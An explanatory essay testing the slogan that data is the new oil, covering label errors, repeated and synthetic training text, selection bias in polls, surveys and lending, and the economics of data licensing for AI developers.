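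The theoretical rule for yes-or-no labels is harsher. If a share η of them is flipped at random, D examples are worth only about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. Subramanyam and colleagues use this classical result to justify their formula. By this rule, 10,000 of the telephone company's customer records would be worth about 3,600 clean ones if a fifth of the labels were wrong, and about 400 if two-fifths were wrong.

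The company can use the rule to choose between checking its labels and collecting more records. Checking all 10,000 labels would make its records as useful as 10,000 correctly labeled ones, up from 3,600. The company would need nearly 18,000 new records with the same error rate to get the same benefit. Checking is therefore cheaper unless it costs more than about 1.8 times as much per record as collecting. This holds only for random errors, because new records would repeat systematic errors.

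### Reading the same text again

A developer who has run out of good text can train on it more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the benefit in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A second pass was worth between 87 and 102 percent as much as new text, but the value then declined. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones after about five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

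*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that repeating the training text too many times can make a model worse, although a common assumption is that further passes eventually just add nothing. In about a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could compare, a model trained repeatedly on a text did worse than one trained on it once, because it had begun to memorise. A larger model does not make up for having little data, because larger models began to memorise sooner on the same amount of text. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion.

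Better training methods can postpone the problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reduces memorisation by penalising needlessly complicated solutions, and averages the predictions of several models. Chai and Xiong also found that order matters, with much worse results when they repeated one portion of the data many times before moving on than when they spread the repeats out. Their models had at most two billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for the largest models.

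#### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training examples. The model can paraphrase existing pages, or a large model's answers can be used to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 percent as much computing power to train.

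*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses a single formula to compare the effectiveness of three kinds of derived text (repeated, paraphrased and distilled) with that of fresh text. It distinguishes cases in which the main limit is computing power, data or model size. Derived text is useful mainly when data are the limit, since a developer short of computing power cannot train on all the fresh text available.

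Synthetic examples weaken Kai-Fu Lee's argument that there is no data like more data, because a developer can now make useful examples instead of recording them. But a paraphrase of a firm's records can contain only facts that were already in the records or the model that wrote it. For example, the telephone company could generate records for a million plausible customers and still not know why its real customers leave.

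### What "algorithmic progress" includes

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This counts against the view that whoever has the most data will win, because it attributes most of the improvement to better methods. Data could still account for some of that progress, because researchers usually define algorithmic progress as a fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, which better data can cause. The DataComp-LM filter would count as algorithmic progress under that definition.

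The post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives its author's personal view that better data may account for most of the measured progress. The author points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at particular tasks, and now spend billions of dollars on data. The author's best guess is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, with 80 percent confidence that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

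Whether better data explains the recent progress in AI is not settled. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Another possible explanation is that a few inventions save more computing power in larger models. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Either way, the amount of raw data explains less of the recent progress than the slogan "data is the new oil" suggests.

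### A firm with thousands of records

Most companies will never train a model on trillions of words, so they should not use a formula that describes such training. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) shows that the formula breaks down when data are scarce. For a model trained on 1,000 tokens, the corrected version of that formula predicts a loss of nearly 170, while random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. Bryant's replacement levels off at the loss from random guessing and accounts for repeated data. Under this new formula, the best choice as data become more expensive is a smaller dataset with more training passes. Data are usually expensive for firms that pay experts to label them.

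Firms can instead use a model already trained on other data. For tables of customers, patients or machine parts, the best-known example is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Nature, 2025). They trained a network on millions of synthetic tables, each with its own hidden rule linking the columns to the answer, so it learned to infer such rules in general. A firm gives the network its labelled records and the new cases together, and the network returns predictions without further training.

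On tables with up to 10,000 rows, the TabPFN model beat the previous best methods by a wide margin. In classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods did after four hours of tuning. Later models handle larger tables. TabPFN-2.5, for example, accepts up to 50,000 rows. A firm with a few thousand good records and a clear question therefore has less reason than before to say it doesn't have enough data for AI.

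If anything, data quality matters more with these models. TabPFN learned from synthetic tables what rules in tables tend to look like, but it learned nothing about this company, such as what status 7 means. With 2,000 records, there are also far fewer correct labels to offset a wrong one.

A company that already has labelled records can find out cheaply whether more would help. Suppose the telephone company trains a model on 2,000 records, then on 4,000 and 8,000, and tests each version on the same carefully checked customers. The error rates are 18, 16.5 and 15.45 percent. The first doubling cut the error by 1.5 percentage points and the second by 1.05, or 70 percent as much. If each further doubling also helps 70 percent as much as the one before, another 8,000 records will cut the error by about 0.7 points, and it will stay above 13 percent however many records the company adds. Going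 lower would require better columns or labels.

The test takes an afternoon, and few companies that complain of having too little data seem to have tried it. Its main weakness is that it can only measure performance on customers like those in the records, so a company with records only from Leeds couldn't use it to measure performance on customers in Bristol.

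## Why a large sample does not remove bias

Statisticians can calculate how far a gap in the data, such as having records only from Leeds, distorts an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of N people, of whom a data set records a share f. The average of the recorded values misses the average for the whole population by

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

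Here σ is the standard deviation of the values in the population, so averages are harder to estimate when people differ more. The square root depends on the quantity of data and shrinks to zero as f approaches 1. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's value and whether the data set includes that person (1 if it does, 0 if not). It is close to zero if people's values have nothing to do with their chance of being recorded.

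Meng's formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however people came to be in the data, as long as the recorded values are true. The recorded average minus the true average equals the covariance between value and inclusion, divided by f, the share of people included. Inclusion equals 1 for people in the data and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, or ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives Meng's result.

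Suppose the telephone company has 1,000 customers, half of them satisfied, and 100 answer a questionnaire. If 60 of the 100 are satisfied, the company will overestimate satisfaction by 10 percentage points. The fraction who answered, f, is 0.1, so √((1 − f)/f) is 3. The standard deviation of satisfaction is 0.5. The error of 0.1 equals ρ × 3 × 0.5, so ρ, the correlation between being satisfied and answering, must be about 0.067.

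A simple random sample of m people typically misses by about σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error in Meng's formula and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The company's 100 answers are worth 25 from customers chosen at random. If it had a million customers and 100,000 of them answered in the same proportions, f and ρ would be the same, so the 100,000 answers would also be worth 25.

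### What 2.3 million voters are worth

Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guessed that all the late polls together might have reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He estimated ρ by comparing a large election survey with the actual results, and got about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters. The effective sample size is then 0.01/0.99 divided by 0.005², or about 400.

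A correlation of only −0.005 between supporting Trump and answering a poll means that, in an evenly split electorate, 95 of every 10,000 Trump supporters answer, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. The combined poll would put Trump at 47.5 percent instead of 50, an error of 2.5 points, even though its official margin of error would be less than 0.07 points. A random sample of 400 has a margin of about 5 points.

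The 2.3 million is a guess, and the calculation ignores people who changed their minds or answered several polls, although Meng notes that these complications would only make the data worth less. The result also depends heavily on the gap in response rates. If that gap were a tenth as large, the answers would be worth 40,000 random ones, which is enough for most purposes but less than 2 percent of the number collected.

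Random selection keeps ρ to around 1/√N, which is about 0.00007 for the American electorate. When people choose whether to answer, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. The error, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, therefore grows with the square root of the population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern in state results from a 2024 election survey. Estimates of Trump's vote were within the expected margin in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by more than ten standard deviations in California and Texas, which had some of the biggest samples. The pattern was weaker for Kamala Harris's vote.

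### Three surveys of vaccination

In 2021 statisticians had a rare chance to check large surveys against the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting vaccine doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's figures with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. Carnegie Mellon University ran one through Facebook, the Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse, and the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran the third.

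| Survey | Usual number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 | Margin of error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 0.2 points |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points | 0.8 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4 points | 3.4 points |

The last column approximates each survey's margin of error from the number of responses and the extra variation that the survey's weights introduce. A margin of error measures how much the result would vary if the pollsters repeated the survey in the same way with different people. A larger sample reduces that variation but not an error that would recur every time, which is why the large surveys were so misleading. The Facebook survey's margin was close to zero, but its estimate was 17 points too high, so a reader who trusted the margin would have ruled out the true figure. The Axios-Ipsos margin was wide enough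 to include the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were worth fewer than 10 from a random sample. This is partly because the survey underrepresented people with no education beyond high school, who were less likely to be vaccinated. They make up 39 percent of American adults but were only 21 percent of the Facebook sample, even after weighting. The Axios-Ipsos survey recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. One wave included only 21 such people, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

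Some of the difference may come from how the surveys asked about vaccination. *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply by the designers of the Facebook survey, points out that Axios-Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had been vaccinated, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer. An unvaccinated person could say yes if a relative had been vaccinated, which may have reduced the temptation to lie. Meng's formula can't separate the error caused by false answers from the error caused by people missing from the sample.

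The pattern also appeared in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a survey with a median of 25,000 responses to one with 2,700. The larger survey's error averaged 37 percent and the smaller one's 14 percent. But small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of vaccination and found that 29 differed significantly from the official rate, 24 of them overstating it. A small survey's advantage is that its sponsor can afford to pursue people who are hard to reach.

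### When the meaning of the data changes

Meng's formula assumes that each record measures the right thing. It would show no error in the hospital bills that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, even though bills were a poor measure of illness. Google Flu Trends had a similar problem on a much larger scale.

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The CDC publishes such figures from medical reports, but usually about two weeks late. By February 2013, Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

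One cause was how Google chose the search terms. Its engineers looked through 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 past data points from the CDC. Even if only one term in a million matched by luck, there would be 50 such terms. Many others rise and fall with the flu because they are also seasonal. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example, because it is a winter sport. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. Each search term is a column in the dataset, and adding columns without adding rows makes false matches more likely.

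The other likely cause was changes to Google's own search engine. In June 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might now click through to a page of results about flu. Google Flu Trends assumed a fixed relationship between illness and the share of searches about flu. Once Google started prompting such searches, the same number of sick people could produce more of them.

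The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Google never published its list of terms, so outsiders could not rerun the system. Alarming news reports probably also led healthy people to search, but they can't easily explain two years of overestimates. The errors also closely tracked searches for flu treatments and for the difference between flu and a cold, both of which Google's changes would have encouraged.

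A simple forecast from earlier CDC reports and the time of year was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.31 compared with 0.49. Combining the two lowered the error to 0.23, so the search data did contain useful information once corrected against a smaller, better source. In *Twitter*, a reply to other scientists, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed that the faults they had diagnosed in Google Flu Trends are not inherent in big data.

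### A lender that sees only the people it approved

Businesses often create selection bias through their own decisions. A lender has repayment records only for the loans it granted, so its training set leaves out every applicant it turned down.

Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply for loans. The loan officers look at bank statements, which nobody enters in the database, and approve the 200 applicants whose statements look healthy. Of these, 20 fail to repay. Of the 800 the officers refuse, 400 would have failed to repay. The true default rate for self-employed applicants is 42 percent, but the lender's records show 10 percent. If the lender replaces its officers with a model trained on those records, the model will rate self-employed people as good risks and approve many whom the officers would have refused.

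With ten times as many past applications, the lender would have records of 2,000 such loans, and the rate among them would still be 10 percent. Unlike random label errors, the officers' decisions all push the rate in the same direction.

Hardly any lenders can measure this bias, because they would have to approve people they expect to lose money on. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applicants chosen at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66 percent of them fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way. An estimate for all applicants based on the larger group would therefore be off by 27 points, which makes it about as accurate as an estimate based on three applicants chosen at random.

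The lender also overestimates how well its model works, because the test set has the same gap as the training set. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly approved applicants, retrained its model on the results and used the new model to approve more. When they tested the model on past borrowers, they estimated that 1.4 percent of the people it approved would default. Among new applicants, the figure was 21 percent. A lender that based its interest rates on that test would lose a great deal of money.

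### When more data does help

Extra data reduces the bias if it includes the people who were missing. The table applies Meng's formula to different levels of coverage.

| Share of the population recorded | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.005 | If ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 404 | 4 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 1,600 |
| 99% | 3,960,000 | 39,600 |

Coverage matters more than the number of records. An official register of 80 percent of a population will usually be more accurate than a random survey of 1 percent in which only 60 percent reply. Meng calculates that the survey would be more accurate only if the register's ρ, the correlation between being recorded and the value being measured, were more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. For a register of half the population, the threshold falls to 13. The rule needs estimates of both correlations. Nobody can calculate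 ρ from the data set alone, because everyone in it has been recorded, so estimating it requires an outside check, such as an election result or a count of vaccine doses.

A lender can check for this bias by approving some applicants at random, as Monedo did. About 1,300 of the 1,967 borrowers it approved this way fell behind on their loans. A company making small loans can perhaps afford that, but a mortgage bank probably can't. The sample can be small, though. Four hundred random approvals would give the share of all applicants who would fall behind to within about 5 percentage points, far more accurately than Monedo's 39,579 ordinary loans.

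#### Weighting the people who are there

Statisticians can also give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the data. In one wave of the Household Pulse, people with no more than a high school education made up 14 percent of respondents but 39 percent of adults, so the Census Bureau counted each of them nearly three times. This works if respondents resemble nonrespondents of the same education, age and race. The Pulse still overestimated vaccination by 14 points, so the two groups evidently differed in some other way. Bradley and colleagues suggest they differed in their politics and in how many lived in rural areas, which the Pulse's weights did not account for.

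They also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. This increased the error by one point, leaving the estimate 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the Axios-Ipsos survey's advantage therefore came from how it recruited people.

For a lender, weighting means that an accepted applicant who had a one in ten chance of approval stands in for ten similar applicants. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, applied this to 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them. The bank approved 63.4 percent of existing customers who applied but only 6.5 percent of new ones, so the few accepted new customers had to represent many others. One borrower stood in for 307 applicants. The weighted result depended so heavily on a few people that the 4,000 loans gave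 only as much information as 342 equally weighted ones, before counting any remaining bias.

Weights based on recorded characteristics also assume that the lender used nothing else to decide, but the officers who looked at bank statements did. Statisticians can sometimes correct for unrecorded reasons if they find a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the approval. Bücker proves that such a characteristic is hard to find when the lender has chosen applicants by their predicted risk, because a good scoring model will already have used anything that helps it predict, except patterns that its formula can't represent.

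Reweighting the data cannot correct for a group that has no members in it. In 2012 the American online lender Lending Club received 180,903 applications from people with credit scores below 660, or 46 percent of the 390,644 applications that *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined. Lending Club lent to none of these applicants, so any estimate of how they would have repaid has to come from a theory about borrowers or from another lender's records.

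At Monedo, weighting was possible but made little difference. If a lender had trained its model only on accepted applicants and then approved the safest 20 to 40 percent of new ones, an average of 23.9 percent of those approved would have fallen behind. Weighting lowered this to 23.5 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, which guesses the outcomes of carefully selected rejected applicants and adds them to the training set, lowered it to 22.1 percent, the lowest rate of any method they tried.

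#### Ranking instead of measuring

The designers of the Facebook survey objected that they had never meant it to measure the national vaccination rate. They wanted to see where and when vaccination rates were changing, and a survey can be useful for that even if its estimates are too high everywhere. Reinhart and Tibshirani asked how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, when most states had similar rates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. For estimating the national rate, a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been as accurate as the survey.

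This use assumes that the bias is about the same everywhere and changes slowly. Bradley and colleagues replied that the survey had also exaggerated the speed of vaccination, since its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. But the error can grow even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. Suppose half of all adults are twice as likely as the rest to get vaccinated and four times as likely to answer surveys. When 20 percent of the first half and 10 percent of the rest have had a dose, the true rate is 15 percent and the survey shows 18. When those figures reach 60 and 30 percent, the true rate is 45 percent and the survey shows 54. The survey does exaggerate the increase, as Bradley and colleagues say, but a state with a higher true rate still gets a higher estimate if people in every state behave this way.

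A lender deciding which current borrowers to call about late payments has no missing group, since its records cover all of them. Even for new applicants, Monedo's biased records were useful for ranking. Two-thirds of the applicants it approved at random fell behind, but a model trained only on accepted applicants could pick out a group in which fewer than a quarter did. Such a ranking works only if the characteristics that went with repayment among accepted applicants also go with it among the rest. The loan officers' records do not meet this condition. If 15 percent of salaried applicants default, a model trained on those records will rank self-employed applicants as safer, because their default rate in the records is 10 percent, although their true rate is 42 percent.

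## How far the economic comparison with oil holds

The slogan that data is the new oil makes a claim about money as well as accuracy. Oil can make its owners rich because customers burn it and have to buy more, one barrel of a given grade can replace another, and traders agree on a price. It also keeps for years, and a country that sells more of it usually earns more. Data differs from oil in most of these ways, and some of the differences make it more valuable.

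### Using data does not use them up

Economists call oil a rival good because once one driver has burned a litre of petrol, nobody else can use it. Data is nonrival, so any number of firms can train models on the same million photographs without using them up. Jones and Tonetti (2020) built a model of the economy on this difference in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They point out that if machinery were nonrival, every car worker could use the whole industry's machines at the same time.

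In a simple version of their model, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × ν

Here ν is the number of workers, D is the amount of data the firm can use, and η measures how much data matter. Each unit of output also creates one unit of data, as when a self-driving car records every mile it drives. If a firm uses all its own data and a share s of the data from N firms, then

D = [α + (1 − α)sN] × Y

where α is the weight of the firm's own data relative to everyone else's. Putting the second equation into the first gives Y^(1−η) = [α + (1 − α)sN]^η × ν, so output rises with the share of data that firms pass on.

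Suppose there are 100 carmakers, α is 0.5 and η is 0.1 (all invented values). The bracket equals 0.5 if no firm shares its data and 50.5 if every firm shares all of it, in which case each firm produces 67 percent more with the same workers. Every firm still has all its own data after sharing, whereas an oil company that gave away half its barrels would have only half left.

The model probably overstates the gain from sharing data, because its output keeps rising with data without limit. Jones and Tonetti mention another model that limits the benefit of data, and suspect that sharing would still raise output. But if prediction error cannot fall below a certain level, as in experiments that vary the amount of data, a carmaker that already has plenty of recordings will gain less from a competitor's.

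According to Quartz (2026), Epoch AI expects developers to have fully used the stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. That means they will have trained on all of it, but the text will still be available for the next model.

#### Why firms keep data to themselves

Jones and Tonetti argue that firms often hoard their data rather than sell it widely, even though sharing it costs so little, because a newcomer could use it to build a better product and replace them. A hospital, for example, could train software to recognise skin cancer using images from its own patients. Software trained on images from every American patient would help more people, but one hospital may gain too little from selling its images to bother.

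In *Why Do People Still Think Data Is the New Oil*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Joshua New gives examples of companies both sharing and hoarding data. Most large drug companies had begun sharing data from past clinical trials with outside researchers, including competitors. Some airlines, however, withheld their prices and available seats from comparison websites that would have helped customers find cheaper flights. The threat to profits may explain the difference, since a drug company is less likely to lose customers by sharing results from an old trial.

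Jones and Tonetti propose letting consumers own the data about themselves. Consumers would weigh their privacy against the money they could earn, and sell their data to many firms at once. In the model, this comes close to the best possible outcome. A ban on selling data would protect privacy but could do more harm than good, because each firm would have only its own data.

The first owner matters, even though trade could move the data to whoever values them most, because Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm. If consumers could, a large firm might pay them for exclusive rights and hoard the data as before. In a reply, the Center for Growth and Opportunity objects that the conclusions also depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The definition matters in practice. A telephone company could still read its list of customers who are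 about to leave if a competitor had a copy, so the file is nonrival. But the list would be worth much less, because the advantage it gives is rival.

### One record is not as good as another

A refinery can replace a barrel of crude with another of the same grade. Data brokers sell advertisers audiences that look equally standard, such as "men aged 25 to 54". They build these audiences by tracking which websites people visit and guessing their age, sex and interests.

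*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) checked more than 90 consumer audiences from 19 data brokers. For most of these audiences, it compared the broker's label with what the same people had said about themselves in an Australian survey panel.

| Audience | Average share who belonged in it | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
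| Men aged 25 to 54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Men | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

An advertiser who bought "men aged 25 to 54" from an average broker would have done slightly worse than one who showed the advertisement to people at random. The best broker was right 42.4 percent of the time and the worst 12.3 percent for the same description. Shared computers caused some of the mistakes. In households with children, 37 percent of the people labelled as men were men, compared with 51 percent in households without children.

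For sex, the comparison with chance is uncertain because it assumes that half of the panel members who could be checked were men. If only 40 percent were, the brokers did a little better than chance. The sports figure is high partly because anyone who played, followed, attended or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested.

Advertisers can also pay a buying platform to choose the brokers and websites. Neumann and colleagues asked six platforms to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54, and on average 59 percent of the showings reached such men, more than twice the rate expected by chance. A thousand showings of a simple banner advertisement cost $4.20 with targeting and $1.67 without. That is 0.71 cents for each man reached with targeting and 0.63 cents without, so the data were not worth buying. For video advertisements, which cost far more to show, targeting lowered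 the price per man from 4.5 cents to 3.2. Whether the same data are worth buying therefore depends on the campaign.

The field tests are old, and the brokers may have improved. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, used 15 brokers and found that people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one. A company that relied on such data to find new customers would tend to miss poorer people, however many profiles it bought.

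### How quickly data lose their value

Data can lose value as it ages because customers move house and change their tastes, whereas crude oil keeps underground for millions of years. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured how fast text loses value. They trained a small language model on posts and comments from each period between 2006 and 2018 on the discussion site Reddit. They then tested each model on text from other periods and worked out how much text from the test period would have given an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth only as much as 50 megabytes of new text.

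Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurement for separate discussion groups in a companion paper, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*. They expressed the results as half-lives, the time text takes to lose half its value for predicting the next word.

| Topic | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| History | over 100 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Films | 27 |
| Technology | 13 |
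| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

People discussing the Roman Empire wrote much the same in 2018 as in 2012, while people discussing hockey had new games and players to talk about. Text about basketball had a half-life of 3.7 years and text about American football 6.9, perhaps because a basketball team plays 82 games a season and a football team played 16. The longest half-lives are extrapolations from about twelve years of text, so they show only that the text aged slowly. Some text aged suddenly. Political text from 2012 lost most of its value in 2015, when the next presidential campaign began.

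Reddit also grew quickly over these years, so some of the apparent ageing may come from new kinds of people joining. The records of a company with stable customers might stay useful for longer.

Valavi and colleagues also proved that an unlimited amount of old data can be worth less than a small amount of new data. Suppose 40 percent of the telephone company's customers used to leave after a price rise, but only 30 percent do now. An infinite number of old records would give an estimate of 40 percent, which is 10 points too high. A random sample of only 21 recent customers would typically be off by the same amount. With 100 recent customers, the typical error is under 5 points. If the company adds 900 old records to those 100, its estimate rises to about 39 percent, and the error roughly doubles.

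A company can give old records less weight instead of deleting them. But the right weights are hard to find because they depend on how much recent data the company has. A small firm may need its old records, while a large one that collects thousands of new records a day can often ignore them.

### What AI developers pay for data

The best economic evidence for the slogan is that AI developers now pay large sums for text they once took from the web for nothing. According to Quartz, the largest disclosed licence is OpenAI's 2024 agreement to pay News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years. Quartz also reports that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. More recently, the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year while suing OpenAI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Playwire, which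 sells advertising services to publishers, reports that News Corp has also signed a licence with Meta. White (2026), in the media newsletter *Pay Us for Our Content*, links to a report of a deal between Google and the publisher Mediahuis.

| Who receives the money | Who pays | Reported sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years | Licence |
| News Corp | Meta | About $50 million a year | Licence for training and product development |
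| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Licence |
| Mediahuis | Google | €40 million | Deal reported in November 2026 |
| Authors and publishers | Anthropic | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book | Settlement over pirated copies |

The prices of many licensing deals remain secret. No price was published for Condé Nast's licence to Meta, which Davies (2026) reported in late November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, or for Anthropic's agreement with the Associated Press that month. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the latter as Anthropic's first payment to a news publisher.

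Estimates of the whole market are unreliable too. Quartz quotes one firm that valued all AI training data sets at $3.59 billion in 2025, and another that valued licensed data sets alone at $4.8 billion in the same year. Licensed data sets are only part of the market, so either at least one of the firms is wrong or they are counting different things.

#### The $3,000 book

The Anthropic settlement is by far the largest sum in the table, but its $3,000 a book compensates for piracy and does not buy permission to train. An earlier ruling in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books. A federal judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). According to the Anthropic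 Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November.

Lawyers interviewed by Fortune (2025) still thought the settlement could lead to a regular market in licences. One warned that smaller firms may not be able to afford the sums that a company as valuable as Anthropic can. Other deals also combine the price of the text with the cost of a lawsuit. For example, the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

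#### Selling the same archive twice

Data is nonrival, so a publisher can license the same material to several buyers, while an oil company can sell a given barrel only once. News Corp has licensed its newspapers to both OpenAI and Meta, and the magazine publisher People Inc. has deals with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta.

Data have no single market price. A barrel of oil of a given grade costs about the same whoever buys it, but the price of an archive depends on how many customers the buyer has, what else it owns and how likely it is to lose in court. The unit of sale also varies. Digiday quotes People Inc.'s chief executive describing the company's deal with OpenAI as "all you can eat" and the one with Microsoft as pay-per-use.

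Buyers have started paying more for new articles than for old ones. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a log of deals in which training is becoming less common. According to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), developers signed two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, with 34 projected for 2026. In these deals, a chatbot typically looks up current articles to answer a question. News accounted for 48 of the deals in the log, and music and audio for 16. This is consistent with Valavi and colleagues' finding on how fast news ages, because a chatbot needs current reporting to answer questions about an ongoing election.

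### Whether more data bring more profit

An oil company that finds another field knows roughly how to drill, extract, refine and sell, the steps listed by JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. A travel company that records every click on its website has no such routine, and must pay engineers to store the records and analysts to look for a use. This partly supports Clive Humby's original point about refining. But a refiner can predict how much petrol a barrel will yield, while the travel company may find nothing it can sell.

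In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) studied whether Amazon's weekly sales forecasts were more accurate for products with longer sales histories and for categories with more products. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the results, forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, but adding products to a category hardly helped.

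If the error due to a short sales history is inversely proportional to the square root of the history's length, each additional week of sales reduces it by less. A product with 13 weeks of sales would need a year of them to halve that error, and four years in total to halve it again.

More weeks of sales data help because each week is another observation of what Amazon wants to forecast. Last July's sales of a garden hose are a good guide to this July's. A new watering can's sales help forecast hose sales only if the two share a pattern, such as rising in dry weather, and sales of existing products in the category have probably already revealed that pattern. Adding products therefore enlarges the database without supplying much of the missing information. For this task, Amazon's huge range gives it less of an advantage over a specialist garden shop than its number of records suggests. The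 result may not apply to recommendations, where purchases of one product can show what else a customer wants. Better forecasts can also contribute to higher profits but do not guarantee them.

Similarly, Chiou and Tucker (2017), as summarized by Jones and Tonetti, found little sign that how long search engines keep records of past searches affects the accuracy of later results. New adds the example of MySpace, which lost to Facebook despite having several more years of user data. One example cannot show how often that happens, but it shows that a head start in data is not always enough.

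#### When exclusive data protect a firm

Data can protect a firm from competitors, sometimes better than oil can. A country that cannot buy oil from one exporter can usually buy it from another, but a developer who wants Reddit's conversations can legitimately buy them only from Reddit, because no other archive contains them. Similarly, a new lender can't easily buy the repayment history of a competitor's borrowers. One data set cannot replace another, which weakens the comparison with oil but strengthens the position of anyone who owns data that others need.

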